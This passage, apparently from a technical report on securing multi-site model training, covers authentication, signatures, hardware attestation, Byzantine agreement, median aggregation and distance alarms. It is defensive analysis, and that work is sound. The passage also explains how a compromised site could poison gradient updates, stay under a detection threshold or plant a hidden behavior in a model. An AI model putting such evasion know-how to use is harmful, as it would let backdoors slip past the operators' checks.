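Developers may have to add authentication themselves. PyTorch, a widely used software library for training models, includes tools for splitting a run across machines. According to its security policy, *SECURITY.md*, these tools send messages unencrypted, have no authorization protocol and accept connections from anywhere, so anybody with access to the network can run their own code on the training machines. RDMA, which lets one machine read and write another's memory directly, also lacks built-in encryption and authentication, according to *Securing High-Performance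 Data Transfers* (2026). These gaps may be acceptable when all the machines are in a locked building, but not when they are connected by a thousand kilometers of fiber.

### What the receiver checks

Each site's message should contain its update, the round number, the site's name, and a hash of the weights the site started from, and the authentication tag should cover all four. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can in practice find two files with the same one. The aggregator recalculates the tag, checks that the round is current, compares the hash with that of its own weights, and checks that the site hasn't already sent a different update for this round. If a check fails, it discards the message and asks for a new copy.

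Lamport, Shostak and Pease pointed out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that a signature is only a piece of data, so no scheme can rule out someone guessing a valid one. But the designer can make the chance of this as small as necessary. A 32-byte tag, for example, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

With authentication, the aggregator accepts every honest update unchanged, whatever its values, so it can take the plain average and keep all of the noise reduction.

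An attacker on the line can still cut it or delay messages, which stops a two-site run. The merged weights need tags too.

Encryption is fast enough for links between sites. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second on NVIDIA's newest platform. At that speed, encrypting one 1.32-gibibyte set of weights from the three-supercomputer run would take about 0.014 seconds, while sending it over a 5-gigabit-per-second link would take 2.3 seconds.

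Tags protect less if the sites combine their updates by ring all-reduce, the usual method inside a data center. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Each site splits its gradient into chunks. With three sites, site 1 sends its values a₁ for one chunk to site 2, site 2 sends the sum a₁ + a₂ to site 3, and site 3 adds a₃ and passes the total around. A valid tag proves to site 3 that the sum came from site 2, but not that site 2 left a₁ intact. A robust rule can't run on these sums either, because no site has all three updates separately.

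The sites can avoid this by sending every update directly to every other site. Each of n sites then sends n − 1 times the size of an update, compared with 2(n − 1)/n times in a ring. This adds no traffic with two sites, 50% with three and 150% with five.

### Bad updates with valid signatures

In the earlier example, a compromised third site sent −17 to make the average −5. If sites must authenticate their messages, the compromised site signs −17 with its own key, and the average is still −5.

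Authentication still lets the operator identify which site sent a bad update. If the site and the aggregator share a key, however, the aggregator could have made the tag itself, so the site's administrators can deny sending the update. A digital signature proves that the site sent it, provided the site has kept its private key secret.

An intruder who copies a site's signing key can sign updates from anywhere. If the real site is still working, the aggregator receives two different updates with valid signatures for the same round, which exposes the theft. An intruder who also controls the site's network connection can avoid this by blocking the genuine update. If the key is kept in a hardware module that signs messages but never releases the key, an intruder on the site's machines can still use the module to sign bad updates, but only until the operator removes the intruder.

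A compromised aggregator can return any weights and sign them with its own key. With so few sites, the simplest remedy is for the aggregator to forward all the signed updates so that each site can repeat the calculation. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, describe a cheaper check, which is part of a protocol for training without a trusted server. For a plain average it would work as follows. Each site publishes a signed hash of its update gᵢ, and the aggregator publishes a hash of the average x that it claims to have calculated. Only then do the participants jointly draw a random vector z. Each site publishes a single number,

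sᵢ = z · (gᵢ − x)

and these numbers must add up to zero. Suppose the updates are (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2), with an average of (1.0, 2.0), but the aggregator claims (1.0, 2.5). If z is (1, 2), the sites publish −1.0, −1.2 and −0.8. The total is −3, so the claim is false. The aggregator can't choose an error that z would miss, because it had to commit to x before anyone knew z.

Gorbunov and colleagues use this check with centered clipping, where the clipped differences also add up to zero. The check doesn't work for the median, which isn't a sum, so the sites would need all the updates to verify it. A bad site can also cover for a bad aggregator by publishing a false number, so randomly chosen participants recalculate some of the others' gradients.

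### What attestation adds

Authentication identifies the site that sent an update, and attestation provides evidence about the program that calculated it. Recent processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep out even the machine's administrators. The hardware records a hash of the program's code and signs it with the chip's key. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the result as a signed attestation that the machine ran the code the customer wanted.

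The protected program can also create its own signing key and include the public key in the attestation. The aggregator can then accept only updates signed by the approved training program, so an administrator at the site can no longer replace an update with −17. This works with two sites, where no aggregation rule can help. The sites can also use attestation to check that the aggregator runs the agreed rule.

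The evidence covers the code but not the data or the arithmetic. The approved program will calculate a bad gradient from poisoned data, and a faulty chip can return wrong numbers while running the right program. If the approved version already contains malicious code from a supplier, every site passes the check.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that someone with physical access to a machine can make it falsely pass attestation. Intel and AMD treat this kind of attack as out of scope. A data center's staff have such access, so attestation protects better against remote intruders than against insiders. A company that owns its machines can at least accept attestations only from processors it knows are in guarded rooms.

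Attestation may also slow training greatly. A protected chip must encrypt and tag everything it sends, including the gradients that GPUs exchange within a site. Lee, Wang and colleagues found that a training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Sending gradients in larger pieces cut the GPT-2-XL slowdown to a factor of 3.03. Even then, protection used two-thirds of the computing time, whereas the median of three wastes at most 26%.

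Newer hardware may do better. NVIDIA says its protections now extend across a full Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. But a large site has many racks. A June 2026 talk at CC Summit, a conference on this kind of protection, still called it a challenge to attest dozens of chips and switches as one system.

### When a site sends its peers different updates

Without a central aggregator, each site sends its update to all the others and calculates the result itself. A bad site can then send different updates to different sites. Suppose honest sites 1 and 2 send 0.9 and 1.1, while site 3 sends 0 to site 1 and 2 to site 2. Site 1 then calculates a median of 0.9 and an average of 0.67, while site 2 calculates a median of 1.1 and an average of 1.33, so the honest sites end up with different models under either rule.

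Sites 1 and 2 could tell each other what they received. But if site 2 reports a 2 from site 3, site 1 can't determine whether site 3 sent two different numbers or site 2 is lying. This is the Byzantine generals problem. A commander sends an order to the other generals, and all the loyal ones must follow the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unsigned messages, a solution for three or more generals exists only if n > 3f, where n is the number of generals and f is the number of disloyal ones. With one bad site, the problem is unsolvable for three sites but solvable for four.

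With four sites, at most one of them bad, each of the three receivers relays the sender's value to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it has. If the sender is honest, two correct copies outvote one lie. If the sender is bad, all three receivers are honest and end up with the same three values. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) derives the same limit, that fewer than a third may be bad, for training among fully connected peers that can send each neighbor something different.

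Signatures let site 1 tell which site lied. Site 2 forwards the message from site 3 with its signature. Site 1 then holds two different messages for the same round, both signed by site 3, so site 3 must have sent both. Lamport and colleagues proved that with signatures, honest participants can agree despite any number of dishonest ones. Each site must know the others' public keys in advance, which a company can easily arrange.

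Forwarding once isn't enough. Site 3 could stay silent at first and send a signed value to site 1 just before the deadline, leaving site 1 no time to forward it. The protocol in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) prevents this by counting a value that arrives in the k-th stage of forwarding only if k different participants have signed it. With one bad site there are two stages, so a value that arrives in the last stage needs two signatures. At least one comes from an honest site, which has already sent the value to everyone. With f bad sites the protocol takes f + 1 stages, and Dolev and Strong proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer.

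The sites can compare signed hashes instead of complete updates, so the extra messages are small. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, participants ban anyone who signs contradictory hashes. If at most one of three sites is bad, the two left after a ban are honest and can go back to plain averaging. Publishing the hashes before the updates also prevents a bad site from seeing the others' updates before choosing its own, so it can't copy an honest update from the same round or steer the average to an exact value.

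Sites can agree on a value that is wrong. If site 3 signs −17 and sends it to both other sites, they agree that it sent −17, and the average is −5. For faulty sensors, Lamport and colleagues noted that their method ensures only that all processors use the same reading, which may be meaningless.

An honest majority becomes necessary again if the agreed value must be one that an honest participant proposed. Agreement then requires n > 3f without signatures and n > 2f with them, according to earlier results summarized in *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication* (Vaidya and Tseng, 2026). For sites that apply a median without an aggregator, signatures therefore increase the number of bad sites that can be tolerated from zero to one among three sites, and from one to two among five. Signatures make no difference with four sites, which can tolerate one bad site, or with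 two, which can tolerate none.

These gains depend on messages arriving on time. The Dolev–Strong protocol relies heavily on every message arriving within a known time, according to the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019). Vaidya and Tseng report that if delays have no known limit, the condition for agreement within a small margin is n > 3f, even with signatures. In a run like the one across three supercomputers, where sites dropped out and returned, a deadline will sometimes exclude an honest site.

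### Which defense covers which problem

In the table, the robust rule is the coordinate-wise median, and the aggregator is honest except in the row on bad aggregators. The figures are the average shifts per round in one weight, calculated earlier for normal noise with standard deviation σ. "No limit" means the result can be anything.

| Problem | Sites | Plain average | Average with authentication | Median | Median with authentication |
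|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link attacker, one site's line | 2 | No limit | Stopped | No limit | Stopped |
| Link attacker, one site's line | 3 / 4 / 5 | No limit | Stopped | 0.56σ / 0.42σ / 0.30σ | Stopped |
| Link attacker, all lines | 2 to 5 | No limit | Stopped | No limit | Stopped |
| One bad site | 2 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| One bad site | 3 / 4 / 5 | No limit | No limit | 0.56σ / 0.42σ / 0.30σ | 0.56σ / 0.42σ / 0.30σ |
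| Bad aggregator | 2 to 5 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Honest fault at one site | 2 | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Honest fault at one site | 3 / 4 / 5 | No limit | No limit | Up to 0.56σ / 0.42σ / 0.30σ | Up to 0.56σ / 0.42σ / 0.30σ |

A median makes little sense without authentication, because an attacker who can reach two of three lines controls a majority of the inputs.

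Accidental faults at honest sites are a weak reason to use a median. Their effects partly cancel across rounds because nobody chooses their direction, and the aggregator can catch huge or undefined values with a simple size check, even when only two sites participate.

### When a robust rule pays for itself

Suppose that a rule uses up a share c of the run's computing. Let p be the chance that a site is compromised, r the share of the resulting harm that the rule averts, and L the harm as a multiple of what the run costs. The rule pays for itself if

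p · r · L > c

c is at most 0.26 for the median at three sites and 0.12 for the trimmed mean at five, based on the efficiency figures in the section on honest runs. L = 1 could describe an attack that forces the company to repeat the whole run, and L = 10 a hidden behavior that it discovers only after releasing the model. The table gives the smallest p at which the rule breaks even.

| Rule | L | r = 100% | r = 50% | r = 10% |
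|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 3 sites (c = 0.26) | 1 | 26% | 52% | Never |
| Median, 3 sites (c = 0.26) | 10 | 2.6% | 5.2% | 26% |
| Trimmed mean, 5 sites (c = 0.12) | 1 | 12% | 24% | Never |
| Trimmed mean, 5 sites (c = 0.12) | 10 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 12% |

If each site independently has a 1% chance of compromise, as in the earlier example, the chance that exactly one is compromised is 2.94% with three sites and 4.80% with five. At L = 1, neither rule can avert enough harm to be worthwhile. At L = 10, the three-site median must avert 88% of the harm to be worthwhile, while the five-site trimmed mean must avert only 25%. Authentication has so little downside that it is worthwhile at almost any p.

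However, r tends to be high when L is low. A robust rule averts nearly all the harm from a crude attack that ruins the model, but that harm is small because engineers would restore a saved copy. A hidden behavior could do far more harm, but an attacker may be able to plant it with small changes that the median lets through. The published tests give no value of r for this case.

A robust rule is most valuable against attacks that engineers would miss but that need an update far outside the honest range. One example is replacing the whole model in a single round with a version that behaves normally on ordinary text. However, an operator may be able to catch this attack without a robust rule.

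### Averaging with an alarm

The operator can keep the plain average, measure the distances between updates before applying it, and halt the run if a distance is abnormal. This check doesn't affect training unless it halts the run.

Suppose the data are shuffled, the sites exchange gradients at every step, and each honest update has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of d weights. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2σ²d. With a million weights, the standard deviation of this squared distance is 0.14% of its mean, so the operator can set a tight limit on the distance between updates. An update that replaces the whole model would almost certainly exceed that limit.

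A careful attacker can stay below the alarm's threshold by sending an estimate of the true gradient plus a shift of about σ√d, as in the attack described earlier for Krum. With a million weights the shift is 1,000σ, which moves the average by 500σ with two sites, 333σ with three and 200σ with five. The median allows shifts of 564σ with three sites and 297σ with five, so under these assumptions the alarm limits the attacker more tightly. But unlike the median, the alarm doesn't stop the attacker from putting the whole shift into one weight, unless the operator also sets a threshold for each weight.

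The operator can make the test stricter by adding up the differences between sites over many rounds, much like the running sums described earlier. The largest steady shift that goes undetected over T rounds is about σ√(d/T) per round, which is 100σ for 100 rounds and 10σ for 10,000. This again works only if the honest sites' data have no lasting differences.

With two sites, there is only one distance, so an alarm can't show which site is responsible. The engineers have to repeat the logged calculation on a trusted machine outside both sites and compare the result with each site's signed hash.

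With three sites, there are three distances between updates. If site 3 is unusually far from both of the others and they are a normal distance apart, site 3 is the bad one, provided that at most one site is bad. Two honest sites with different batches never send nearly identical updates, so a very short distance means that one site copied the other, but the distance doesn't show which.

The test is much weaker for outer gradients like Google's, which are nearly at right angles to each other. Two honest gradients of length 1 are about 1.41 apart. A bad site can send any vector of length 1 at right angles to the honest ones, and every distance will look normal while a third of that vector enters the average of three.

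If a 90-day run had ten false alarms and each took three hours to resolve, the run would lose 1.4% of its time. With three sites and the 2.94% chance of compromise used above, such an alarm would make up for that lost time even at L = 1 if it averted 47% of the harm. Alarms that an attacker sets off on purpose would add to the lost time, and with two sites the engineers would have to investigate both after every alarm.

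Random checks can catch some of what the distances miss. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, randomly chosen participants recalculate another participant's gradient for one step instead of calculating their own, and attackers can't predict who will be checked. Public random numbers determine the batches, so anyone with the data can repeat a calculation. If an accusation proves false, the participants ban the accuser.

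Three sites could run one such check every 20 rounds on average, at random times, with one site recalculating another's gradient. This would add about 1.7% to the computing. A bad site that cheats in every round has a one-in-three chance of being caught at each check. It would go undetected through five checks, or about 100 rounds, 13% of the time, and through fifty checks almost never. If it cheats in only one round, the chance of catching it is 1 in 60. The sites also need hardware and software that give exactly the same result for the same calculation, because any rounding difference changes the hash.

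A participant in this protocol can also remove another for a violation that nobody else can verify, such as refusing to send data to one peer. The accuser has to leave as well, which discourages false accusations. Losing two participants hardly matters when there are hundreds. With three sites, one of them bad, it leaves a single honest site, and with two sites it ends the run.
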